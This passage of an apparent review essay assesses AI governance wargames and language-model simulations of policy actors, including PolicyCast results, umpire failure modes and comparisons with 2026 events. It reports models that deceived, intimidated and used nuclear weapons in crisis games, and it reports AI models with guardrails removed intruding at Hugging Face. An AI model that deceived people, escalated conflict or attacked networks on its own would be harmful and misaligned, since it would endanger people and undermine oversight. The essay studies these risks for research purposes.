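The joint prompt scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher than independent agents, and letting the agents revise changed their scores by at most 0.02. The joint prompt was also better at identifying who would be affected, with F1 scores of 0.31 to 0.39 compared with 0.25 to 0.28 for separate agents, but no version did this well. A simple method that compares the wording of policies and actors scored 0.30, higher than the separate agents. The low F1 scores matter to anyone who hopes to use a model to find stakeholders missing from an exercise.

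Le and colleagues think showing a model all the stakeholders together helps it compare them. This makes sense because a copy that plays a trade union and is shown only a bill on chip exports has nothing to compare the union's stake with, whereas a model that is also shown chipmakers and customs agencies may identify them as much more affected.

However, the versions differed in the role given to the model as well as in the number of prompts. The joint prompt asked for a neutral policy analyst's view, while each separate agent was told that it was the actor and should reason only from its own interests. The correct answers came from published expert analyses, so a model imitating an analyst had an advantage over one imitating a lobbyist, who might call a mild new duty harmful. To find out which difference mattered, Le and colleagues could have the model answer as a neutral analyst about one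 actor at a time, and have it answer as each of the 34 actors in turn within a single prompt.

The result shows that simply dividing a question among many agents can make the answers worse. It doesn't contradict Green's finding that role-playing improves forecasts, because his players had to negotiate an outcome. PolicyCast's agents mostly judge how a bill would affect them, which doesn't depend on how a negotiation goes.

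Examples seem safer than descriptions in role briefs. Giving the models 16 earlier cases with the correct answers raised their scores in eight of nine settings. Describing what each actor does, wants and fears helped GPT-3.5 but lowered the score of DeepSeek-V3's independent agents from 0.61 to 0.45. Adding the examples then raised it to 0.72.

Training helped even more. Le and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model about a tenth the size of Qwen2.5-72B, on earlier policies. Across the 12 broad categories, it scored 0.85 for benefit and harm, compared with 0.67 for the best of the larger models, which had no such training. Some of this gain may come from the model learning how the labels were produced, because automatic methods supplied many of them in both training and testing. On named organisations, where people had researched the correct answers, training raised the score only from 0.61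 to 0.69.

### What the agents' conversations changed

Longer conversations did not help either. In a test on 20 policies, agents running on Qwen2.5-72B exchanged messages for 20 rounds. Their score for benefit and harm fell by 0.09 when they chose whom to lobby and by 0.04 when they all read each other's answers. A debate format left the score about the same, mainly because the agents changed only 4% of their answers.

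A small pilot suggests that conversation might be useful when agents have different information. Each agent saw only the part of the policy that applied to it and gave a one-line reason for its prediction. After reading one another's reasons, the agents corrected three of 74 predictions and made no correct ones wrong. This is weak evidence, because three corrections are very few and the agents in the comparison group had not given reasons. But the setup is closer to a real dispute over an AI model, in which the developer has test results that the regulator has not seen.

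The agents could also seem, in a transcript, to compromise when they had not. Le and colleagues simulated talks about the chip export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022. In three runs of ten rounds each, no actor changed its recorded position. In one of these runs, the agents said 13 times that they had moved, but in 12 of those cases they were only repeating that they wanted to expand the controls.

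In a related task, the agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which linked American and Chinese actors. When the instructions asked agents to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did. The two countries' interests had not changed, so neither result provides much evidence about whether they would cooperate, even though players of Intelligence Rising also formed national blocs.

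Le and colleagues tested persuasion more carefully by replaying 121 proposals that agents had accepted from a partner. They returned each recipient to the same starting point and varied what it read. Another language model, which was not shown what the recipient had read, judged whether the recipient took the proposed action.

| What the recipient read | Took the action |
|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
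| The partner's full pitch | 35.5% |
| The action, named only as an option | 40.5% |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The pitch worked, apparently because it mentioned the action rather than because of the partner's arguments. The percentages are not general rates of persuasion, since the recipients had accepted all of these proposals the first time and DeepSeek-V3 played every recipient. People who lobby officials also sometimes succeed just by mentioning an option, but an official who has already considered it would need a better argument.

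A designer can change a simulation's outcome without meaning to. An agent playing a union may never call a strike if its instructions don't mention strikes, and may call one too readily if they do. Organisers should run the simulation with both versions of the instructions before concluding anything about how militant unions would be.

### A partnership that the records do not show

In 2024, the US government ran a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power. Le and colleagues had agents play the organisations involved and propose joint projects to one another. The agent playing NVIDIA proposed working with Microsoft to provide computing infrastructure for the pilot, and Microsoft's agent independently proposed much the same thing to NVIDIA.

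According to the records, NVIDIA committed $30 million and Microsoft $20 million separately, as two of six companies that contributed to the federal programme. The simulation turned this government-convened programme into a private deal between the two companies. The deal sounds credible because both sides suggest it in the simulation and both companies did take part in the pilot. But it could badly mislead a policymaker, because in a private deal the companies would set the terms, and a university refused access would have nobody in government to complain to.

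The two agents' choice of each other is also weak evidence, because both were copies of the same trained model and so their choices were not fully independent. Across 15 policies, agents made 74 proposals, and seven pairs chose each other. Le and colleagues have no systematic record of real alliances to check the other six pairs against.

### Old models and uncertain labels

GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B are far less capable than the models of late 2026. A stronger model might be better at staying in role or judging a bill from one actor's position, so the joint prompt's lead might shrink or disappear. Le and colleagues included an old model because one trained before a policy existed cannot have learned the policy's outcome from its training data. This precaution was not fully reliable, since GPT-3.5's official training cutoff was September 2021, yet its answers to four of six questions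 about events from 2023 onwards contained terms specific to the outcome.

The correct answers for the 34 roles are uncertain because another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, extracted them from the expert analyses. Two people who labelled 90 cases about named organisations agreed on 72% of them. They agreed on 95% of the cases that both had labelled as benefit or harm, so they disagreed mostly about whether there was a clear effect. A model's mistakes about who is affected may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of the question.

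The data also come mainly from English-language public records, which contain little about private negotiations. Predicting that a bill will harm chipmakers is very different from predicting what a chipmaker will do during a cyberattack.

### Do models behave like people in a crisis?

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models behave in the same wargame. Teams drawn from 107 experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models then simulated the teams. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' choices.

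Language models were also aggressive in other early work. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a game in which all five models tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. In 2026, Kenneth Payne had models that were then among the best play rival nuclear powers that could announce one intention and then do something else. His paper *Shall we play a game?* reports that the models used this freedom to deceive and intimidate each other, and that they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his simulations.

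League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, also expected escalation, but the language models playing two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute avoided war. They avoided it again when one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. A nuclear exchange occurred only when League and Dawson gave that state the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

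League and Dawson played each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Players in their first two versions set their own goals, and all players described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered. PolicyCast's replay suggests that the menu may have, since simply naming an action made agents take it much more often.

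The same problem would affect a simulation of AI companies. An agent told to get OpenAI's next model released before Google's might refuse a six-week delay that it would have accepted if told only to play OpenAI. Researchers should change that instruction and run the game again before treating the refusal as a finding about OpenAI.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. It therefore repeats each test of current models, shuffles the order of the answers and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. These checks show whether a model's choice is stable, but not whether a government would ever make it.

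The choice of model can also influence how an actor behaves. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) had eight models play out a dispute over Greenland and found that their behaviour depended on where each model came from. Using the same model for every role therefore builds one outlook into the whole game. The study had no human players, and it recommends that policy students or experts play the game with the same roles and eight actions.

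An obvious experiment for AI governance would have Claude play Anthropic, GPT play OpenAI and Gemini play Google, but nobody seems to have published one. Using different models would add some variety. But if Claude's Anthropic were more cautious than GPT's OpenAI, the difference might come from the model, from what it had read about the company or from the company's real interests. Organisers would have to rotate the models through all the roles to separate the effect of the model from that of the role. If Anthropic remained cautious whichever model played it, the role would be the better explanation.

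### Two objections to replacing people

Some critics think better models would not solve the problem. In an essay in War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue that games played entirely by language models rest on a "category error", because wargaming is a method for studying human thinking. They write that such games can teach us about language models but little about a nuclear conflict that people control.

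This is a strong objection to using the games as evidence about how officials feel or reason under pressure. It is weaker when the games are used to predict what an organisation will decide, because a method can forecast a decision without reproducing the thinking behind it. It hardly applies to one role in the AI 2027 exercise, the AI itself. A human player has to guess how an AI would behave, whereas a language model is at least an AI, though it may be much less capable than the one in the scenario.

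Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play as professionals do. Unlike professionals, models hold no grudges against facilitators, have no favourites among the other players, and draw on far more information than any expert could remember. Cohen also doubts that a model willing to break rules to finish a task would reliably keep a secret, which is a concern for any game with private briefings.

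Human players don't share the real actors' histories either. The students in Green's role-plays had never been on strike with the nurses they represented, and they still forecast better than experts. So lacking an actor's history does not prove that a player will be inaccurate. But the students had ordinary experience of bargaining and losing face, and nobody has shown that language models have a good enough substitute. In Pham and colleagues' race between two companies, some models chose unsafe development far more or far less often than people did, which suggests that at least some models don't.

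### When the model is also the umpire

Language models can make the players' moves and also decide the outcomes. The game in the Stanford brief used a separate model to describe the consequences of each country's actions. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that combining these roles is dangerous because text generated by models then determines both what an actor attempts and what happens in the game.

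Matlin names five ways in which such games can fail. They are easiest to understand through a simulation of a decision to release an AI model:

- Decision laundering: a minister who already wants to approve the release presents the simulation as independent support.
- Adjudication opacity: the umpire rules that a safeguard failed, and nobody can find out why.
- Role collapse: the regulator, the developer and the union begin to sound like the same helpful assistant.
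- Escalation through adjudication: the players act moderately, but the umpire keeps describing the results as disasters.
- Failure of strategic imagination: no player tries anything surprising, so everyone wrongly concludes that no surprise is likely.

*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of how role collapse might begin. It describes tests of Snow Globe, a system that the CIA and the investment organisation In-Q-Tel have used for open-ended wargames. With the small model Mistral 7B, characters often leaned towards diplomacy even when their role called for something else. GPT-3.5 had this problem to a lesser degree, so a larger model may help.

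Language models acting as umpires make mistakes even when the rules are clear. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested them as referees of a horror role-playing game, using phrasing that players naturally use to try to get their way. On average, the models ruled incorrectly in 8% to 10% of cases, depending on the setting, and error rates varied much more between models. An umpire that made independent mistakes at a rate of 9% would have about an 85% chance of making at least one in a game with 20 rulings.

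The test left out ambiguous social situations, where human referees would also disagree, but these are the situations that umpires in AI governance games most often have to rule on. It is much harder to decide whether a boycott changes a company's mind than whether a character can jump a gap. An umpire swayed by confident phrasing would favour whichever actor writes best.

Organisers can reduce this risk by removing rhetoric from a move before the umpire sees it, or by asking several different models to rule and sending disagreements to a person. Wargaming methods may also be useful in AI evaluation. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies the practices of traditional wargame umpires to the language models that grade other AI systems.

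Matlin concludes that wargames that use language models should not inform policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. Ordinary benchmarks would not be enough, so a good PolicyCast score would not replace the safety case. For now, Matlin would use open-ended wargames only to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions.

That standard is stricter than the one people usually apply to exercises with human players. Much of the evidence from Intelligence Rising consists of facilitators' memories, which outsiders could not audit. But a facilitator can at least explain a ruling and hear the players' objections, and a flawed human game cannot be rerun a thousand times overnight. Matlin's demand seems right when a government wants to cite a simulation's outcome, but excessive when a facilitator asks a model to suggest five possible second turns and then picks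 one.

### What cheap repetition is good for

The best argument for language-model simulations is that a designer can change one thing and run the game again. League and Dawson point out that human games have too many variables to control, including the players' backgrounds and moods, and that even a well-funded programme could not run enough games to separate their effects. PolicyCast's replay needed only 484 short responses from a model, whereas an experiment with people on that scale would take months.

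Running a simulation many times does not show whether the model is accurate. If a model wrongly portrays regulators as always backing down, they will back down in every one of a thousand runs, and the margin of error will be very narrow. Repeated runs are more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. An organiser could run a scenario 200 times with a union and 200 times without one, look for the turn at which the two sets diverge, and spend the budget for human players on that turn.

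Models can also help human players. In a Snow Globe game in April 2025, each of the six players had an AI assistant. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey said the assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. With only six players, that must mean three people out of four, which is encouraging but weak evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also sees promise in using models to generate varied starting scenarios, but warns that other uses need much more research before they improve an exercise instead of distorting it.

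*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated stakeholders to map disagreement. Its design is based on needs that UN staff described. The system draws up a list of stakeholders, each with a demographic background and a set of values. The stakeholders then make proposals and object to one another's. An objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and it counts as conceded if nobody answers it. Finally, the system reports how each proposal looks under several sets of values, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

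If the stakeholders disagree, KITA AI reports the disagreement as a result and gives the reasons on each side. This is a sensible response to a known weakness. Le and colleagues cite work in which groups of language models drifted towards consensus when real people would have kept disagreeing. But simulated disagreement can also be unrealistic. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) cites studies that found left-leaning preferences in language models, so an industry lobbyist persona might make a weaker case than a real lobbyist would.

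Mayoral-Macau and colleagues built two tests of the system. The first replays a past policy debate using only web pages from before the debate ended, to see whether the system reproduces the outcome. Because the model may have learned the outcome in training, the second changes the original situation and checks whether the proposals change accordingly. The researchers describe these tests but do not report how often the system passes them. They also warn that its output is not a consultation with the population and that experts should interpret the arguments.

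The list of stakeholders needs the most care because, as Mayoral-Macau and colleagues note, no later step can make up for a missing stakeholder. A language model can propose the list by default, but PolicyCast's low scores for identifying affected groups suggest that the model will overlook some. Users can supply their own list instead. A ministry could ask unions, charities and professional bodies who should be on it, then show each of them what its simulated counterpart argued and ask what the simulation got wrong.

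## How the exercises differ, what makes them realistic, and how they compare with events

A missing stakeholder is as much a problem in games with human players as in language-model simulations. The first table shows which stakeholders are represented in the main exercises.

| Exercise | States | Companies | Civil society and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | United States, China | A few large technology companies | None; dice stand for voters |
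| AI 2027 exercise | United States, China, sometimes allies | Leading AI companies | One seat for the AI safety community, one for the AI |
| Animal advocates' game, Warsaw | Several governments | AI companies, meat and alternative-protein producers | Welfare groups, rights groups, funders, media |
| Day After, cabinet version | Departments of one government | None | None |
| Day After, business and civil society version | None | Business leaders | Civil society leaders |
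| AI incident exercises begun in Reston | US agencies, foreign officials | AI, cloud and security companies | None named |
| Four-actor model | Regulators | Developers | Users, media |
| PolicyCast | Government bodies | Chipmakers, frontier AI labs and others | Civil society groups |

The exercises also differ in who plays and in how much outsiders can check.

| Exercise | Players | What decides the outcome | Runs | Published material |
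|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Mostly people interested in AI risk | Facilitator and dice | 43 reviewed | Outline of the rules, one early game, facilitators' recollections |
| AI 2027 exercise | AI researchers, congressional staff, journalists and others | Facilitator, dice and a fixed pace of AI progress | More than 30 | The original scenario, players' accounts |
| Animal advocates' game, Warsaw | 19 leaders of the animal movement | Organisers and scheduled events | One, after earlier versions | Organisers' account |
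| Day After, cabinet version | Officials and analysts | Second turn written in advance | 20 in three US reports, 3 in Europe | Reports, some with counts for each finding |
| Day After, business and civil society version | People from government, business and civil society | Prepared scenario | 26, including a second scenario | One report on both scenarios |
| AI incident exercises begun in Reston | Staff of the agencies and companies | Discussion | 2 | Scenario, announcement, playbook |
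| Four-actor model | Equations, later language models | Payoffs and a copying rule | As many as needed | Equations, payoffs, example prompt |
| PolicyCast | Language models | Comparison with expert analyses | 153 policies in the main test | Method and scores |

### Who is missing

In the published accounts of the games with human players, no one plays a court or legislature. Intelligence Rising comes closest, with a dice roll that can represent opposition in Congress or a company's legal challenge. Investors and unions may be among the leaders in RAND's business and civil society games, but no one plays them in the other games. The employees in the Warsaw game went on strike without a union, and its funders were donors, not investors. Countries other than the United States, China and a few in Europe are mostly in the background.

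Most of these absent actors have power mainly because they can stop or delay what others have started. A court can suspend an order, a legislature can refuse funding, and an investor can decline to pay for the next data centre. A game without them probably makes presidents and chief executives look freer than they are and events move faster than they would.

An exercise can leave out the actor at the centre of the crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise in Washington about a possible loss of control over an AI at a frontier developer. The roles it mentions are US departments and agencies such as the State Department and the CIA, and foreign actors such as China. If nobody played the developer, participants trying to interpret ambiguous intelligence could not ask the organisation that knew most about the incident.

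The Warsaw game, which had the widest range of human players, was also run only once, whereas RAND could easily repeat its cabinet exercises because all the players sat on one committee. These games' findings about civil society therefore rest on some of the weakest evidence. An organiser with room for one more player could add the absent actor most able to reverse the game's main decision. In a dispute over a government order to a company, that would probably be a court.

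### Making players act like the people they represent

A role brief usually describes what an actor wants, and organisers can base it on records instead of their own impressions. For a developer, these records might include its past release decisions, safety policy, contracts and lawsuits. The research takes days for each role, and public records reveal little about what a company would do in private. If a brief is so detailed that the player has nothing left to decide, the game only reflects the researcher's opinion.

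Players with experience in the roles they play need less help. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) sets out the advice of 17 experienced wargamers, most of them from the American defence world. They wanted players to represent the preferences and beliefs of the people who hold those roles in real life and, ideally, to be those people.

A survey offers some evidence that unfamiliar roles are difficult. For *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023), 30 people in the Netherlands tried out a story-writing task about AI and the news. They reported trouble imagining unfamiliar characters, so the main study had developers write about a developer and news consumers write about a news consumer. However, experienced players are hard to schedule and may have reasons not to be frank, as in Reston.

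If organisers divide an actor into factions, such as a developer's safety and sales staff, each faction needs some power, such as the right to refuse to sign the safety case. Otherwise the split only adds discussion. Factions also make the exercise larger. Downes-Martin and colleagues kept their own discussion teams to about eight people because they found that extra members slow a group down without contributing much.

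### Limiting what players know and can do

Organisers can give each team different information, such as test results that only the developer sees, and study when players disclose it and when they bluff. The facilitator has to keep track of who knows what, and mistakes are easy to make.

*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) uses the term "game artifact" for a defect that corrupts cause and effect in a game. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, gives the example of a display that shows a unit in the wrong place because of a system fault. Organisers cannot treat what follows as a finding because they did not design the fault, though they may be tempted to call it the "fog of war", the uncertainty that real commanders face. In the game with the Singapore Agreement, a war started partly because Alphabet's player misunderstood the rule on secret actions,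 and that misunderstanding was arguably an artifact too.

Budgets and legal limits force players to choose between options, which the officials in RAND's exercises did not have to do. A lawyer could also tell players which orders would require a new law. The drawback is that someone has to invent the prices, which can determine what players buy.

Delays written into the rules stop a government from passing a law in half an hour of play. An organiser might rule that a court case takes three turns and a national campaign takes two. But in a four-turn game, the people playing the court and the campaigners would then have little effect. Starting some slow processes before the game begins would help, such as a lawsuit already awaiting a ruling.

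### Ruling, repeating and recording

The person who adjudicates a game, deciding what follows from the players' moves, should have no stake in the result. Downes-Martin and colleagues advise against letting a sponsor adjudicate or play its own side, and suggest having the sponsor play the opponent instead. For example, if a developer paid for a game about its safeguards, its staff could play the criminals trying to get round them. The group also recommends that an independent board review everything from the assumptions to the analysis. Such a review takes time, and people with no stake in AI may know less about it. The advice is based on experience and structured discussion, so comparing games with and without such a board would be useful.

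An article in War on the Rocks argues for more "analytic" wargames, which organisers design like experiments and run often enough to test a specific hypothesis. This can require many games. Suppose players agree to pause AI development in 50% of ordinary games and 80% of games in which civil society is well organised. By the usual statistical standards, an organiser would need about 39 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 50% and 60%, the organiser would need almost 390 of each. With only ten of each, the organiser could reliably detect only a very large effect. Partly because so many games are needed, researchers often run them online, where players in different countries can take part without travelling, though they may negotiate differently.

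With a transcript, researchers can count how often something happened instead of relying on a facilitator's memory. According to Lawfare, the data from exploratory games come from conversations or a record of players' decisions, and can show what information policymakers need before they decide. Researchers analyse these data by agreeing on categories, such as "company conceals research", and marking the passages that fit.

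In Kieslich and colleagues' study, two of the researchers separately coded 30 stories, compared their categories and agreed on a joint list, and then one of them coded the rest. Having two people code every story would be more reliable but would take much longer. Recording a game may make officials less candid.

In a debrief, players explain their choices after the game, which can reveal whether a surprising move was a strategy or a misunderstanding. Debriefs are easy to run, but players may forget their reasons or think of better ones afterwards. Organisers should therefore ask each player to write down their reasons before the group talks, and should check what players thought the rules were.

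### Why realistic detail can mislead

Realistic detail can change what players decide. In the early 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists at RAND developed rival political-military simulations. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while the social scientists showed restraint, mainly because their game was realistic enough to engage the players' emotions.

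The contrast suggests that a designer can influence the most important decision in a game by choosing how vivid to make the game. But the two groups may also have differed in temperament or training, so the design may not explain the whole contrast. The contrast also doesn't show which game was more accurate, because there was no nuclear war to compare them with.

PolicyEd, the Hoover Institution's education site, notes that senior decision-makers often rely on lessons from games they have played. Highly realistic games can persuade them far more than laboratory evidence. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* highlights the "ecological validity" of wargames, meaning their resemblance to real situations. However, a game can resemble a White House meeting, complete with invented intelligence reports, and still show AI behaving as no real AI would.

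Experts' approval has a similar weakness. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic crisis game with NATO defence attachés that tested whether an AI could credibly simulate a state. Attachés are well placed to notice a move that no government would make. But if they find an AI's behaviour credible, this mainly shows that it fits their expectations, and they and the AI could be wrong about the same things.

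Rubel advises including as much detail as the game's purpose requires and no more, because irrelevant detail can hide what the game is meant to reveal. Chess leaves out almost everything about war, yet many generals have thought it good preparation. A game about who learns of a dangerous test result needs accurate reporting duties and contracts, but it doesn't need simulated news broadcasts.

How much people can learn from a game also depends on the kind of uncertainty involved. Rubel uses a scale by John Hanley, another wargaming specialist. It starts with engineering problems whose elements are known, followed by problems with known odds, then conflicts where the starting position is clear but each side chooses independently. The last category covers problems that people understand too poorly to define in any of these ways. The uncertainty in the nurses' pay dispute came mainly from independent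 choices, whereas a game about superintelligence belongs in the last category. Rubel calls the knowledge that such games produce "indicative" because it points to possibilities and possible causes without proving them.

Some of what players learn is much more reliable because it doesn't depend on how realistic the scenario is. In one homeland security game, a state agency discovered that it had to request federal help formally after a disaster and could not just expect help to arrive. The contacts that companies and agencies made in Reston were also useful regardless of the scenario's realism.

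Downes-Martin and colleagues argue that the opposite of a good wargame is one that seems valid and leads to bad decisions. They borrow three risk factors from research on scientific fraud, which are that people think they already know the answer, that they are under career pressure, and that nobody expects exact replication in their field. Organisers of AI exercises often have strong views about AI, and their games are usually hard to replicate. These risk factors do not prove that anyone is being deceptive, as Downes-Martin and colleagues point out, but they are a good reason to publish the rules and the adjudicator's rulings.

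### Members of the public as authors

Even a very realistic exercise starts from a problem its organisers chose. Members of the public can influence that choice by writing scenarios themselves. Kieslich and colleagues paid 156 EU residents £11 each to write a story of about 300 words on how generative AI might harm the news environment within five years. Participants also had to propose a remedy and say who should be responsible for it.

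The researchers removed stories that were off topic or that a language model had probably written, which left 119 by 35 news consumers, 41 content creators and 43 technology developers. All three groups wrote about lost jobs and inaccurate news. Only news consumers raised mental harm, and only developers raised hacking and freedom of expression. The groups were small, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The writers were also mostly white and well educated, and the instructions asked only about harm, so the stories do not show how people weigh AI's risks against its benefits. But the basic payments came to only about £1,700, so many organisers could afford a similar exercise.

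In later work, language models wrote the stories instead of the public. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) prompted a language model to write about one harm in the United States in 2029 without proposing solutions. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) used stories by GPT-4 because human writers tended to mix several harms together. These stories were easier to respond to, but readers could no longer choose which harm to write about.

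Readers proposed remedies, such as schools teaching students to evaluate the news. Each participant read three stories and suggested four actors and actions after each one. Barnett and colleagues then combined similar proposals and removed those that could not become policy, such as families confronting relatives who were addicted to AI content. This left 228 proposals across ten harms, and a second group rated how far they agreed with them and how urgent they thought them.

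Members of the public had often named a specific branch of government without prompting, such as the legislature or the judiciary, but the researchers merged these into "government". This is a sensible way to shorten a survey, but it removed two of the actors that most games also leave out.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) combines the public's ratings with expert judgement to compare packages of policies. Each package's score is αM − βC + γD, where M is the expected reduction in perceived harm, C is the cost and D is the public's rating. The user chooses the weights α, β and γ.

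To estimate M, a language model rewrites a story as if the package were in force, and a model then rates the severity and reach of the harm in the original and rewritten versions. For C, the researchers rate each proposal from 1 for low cost to 3 for high cost. If even one of them considers a proposal legally or technically impossible, it gets a 4, and the method normally excludes it. D combines agreement and priority on a scale up to 21. The public gave 13.92 to legal action against news organisations that spread fake news, but the experts ruled it out because of press freedom.

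For political manipulation, the 31 proposals can be combined into more than two billion packages. Barnett and colleagues searched them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and slightly alters high-scoring packages. With equal weights, the best packages usually contained only one or two proposals. When harm reduction was the only goal, they contained between 7 and 15, some of them impossible to implement. The answer therefore depends heavily on the user's values, but the user has to state them explicitly.

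The estimate of harm reduction is the weakest part of the method, because a policy can score well simply by working in a story that a language model wrote. People also disagreed widely about the original stories, and the average reliability of their ratings was 0.07, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. On 18 stories with more raters, the model's severity ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with people's, so the model seems reasonably good at predicting average opinion. These ratings are still opinions about stories, and Barnett and colleagues present the packages as a starting point for deliberation.

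By this stage, the public's contribution has become one number in a formula. Designers could keep more of it by asking hospital staff, for instance, to write the first turn of a scenario about an AI-powered attack on hospitals. After the game, the same staff could mark where players misunderstood how a hospital works.

### Auracelle's policy sandbox

Auracelle AI Governance Labs wants several sectors to test rules together before governments adopt them. ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026) announced a 45-minute session on Auracelle's method, held with Bath Spa University in July 2026. Participants from government, civil society, industry, academia and the military negotiate across time zones to test whether a treaty clause or regulation holds up under hostile moves and sudden shocks. The announcement says that no equivalent method exists for testing governance frameworks.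 This overstates the method's novelty, since players of Intelligence Rising negotiated a treaty and then discovered what it had left out.

Auracelle AI Governance Labs' *Auracelle Orion v4* is a related game about cybersecurity. A player spends tokens to reveal hidden information, chooses one of four options and sees the consequences. A formula scores the decision on technical, diplomatic and other qualities, and the player aims for a score of at least 0.50. Players can also load their own policy documents.

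The formula determines whether a rule that works technically but has little support counts as a success. Auracelle AI Governance Labs' *E-AGPO / E-AGSO-HT Suite* promises open, auditable methods for research, but restricts the full documentation and scoring to partners who sign a non-disclosure agreement. It presents no results. Barnett and colleagues' weights are also debatable, but readers can see and change them.

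Inviting civil society to such a game also doesn't give its members a say in the design. A charity worker who picks from four choices written by someone else would have more influence if she could add a fifth or change how the formula scores the options.

### Three patterns and later events

Another way to check realism is to compare patterns from the exercises with later events. In the first pattern, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues had described by February 2025, companies in quite a few games of Intelligence Rising agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources.

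The Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic differs from the exercises because it went to court. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that a California court had ruled a month earlier that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation.

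Players could hardly have reached this outcome in a game without a court. But a company that sues the Pentagon attracts more attention than companies that quietly reach an agreement with it, so one lawsuit does not show that agreements are rare.

The second pattern is the attribution problem in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, where the unknown attackers turned out to be AI agents acting on their own. The closest real event is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Axios reports that researchers had deliberately turned off the models' guardrails, and cites sources who said the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, said security leaders should be able to spot an AI inside their network and shut it down quickly. The officials in RAND's exercise wanted much the same abilities.

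The intrusion matches the scenario's premise that an AI could attack without orders and that its origin might not be obvious at first. The harder part of the attribution problem still cannot be tested, because investigators traced the intrusion to an American company and no president had to choose between retaliating against China and asking for its help.

The third pattern is that most exercises give public politics only a small part, which fits the 2026 US midterm elections poorly. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in Transformer, reports that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well while the industry's groups did poorly. Players cannot run such campaigns in a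 game that represents voters with a die.

However, Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This is consistent with Intelligence Rising, where AI became the decisive issue in only a few presidential elections. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, so it is too early to say how much the result will change AI policy.

These comparisons are weak evidence because they were easy to pick after the events. The exercises contain dozens of patterns, many of them vague, and there is always new AI news to compare them with. A different selection would give a different impression. Including OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra would add a mismatch with Intelligence Rising, while including Anthropic's refusal of British testing would add a match with the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe.

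If an exercise helped people prevent what it described, a mismatch with later events may even be a sign of success, as Gartenstein-Ross and Urban point out with their Taiwan example.

A fairer test would start before the events. After a series of games, organisers could publish ten statements with deadlines, such as "a court will block a government order to a frontier developer by the end of 2028", along with the share of games in which each came true. Forecasters who had not played would assign probabilities to the same statements. An independent judge would later check all ten against what happened.
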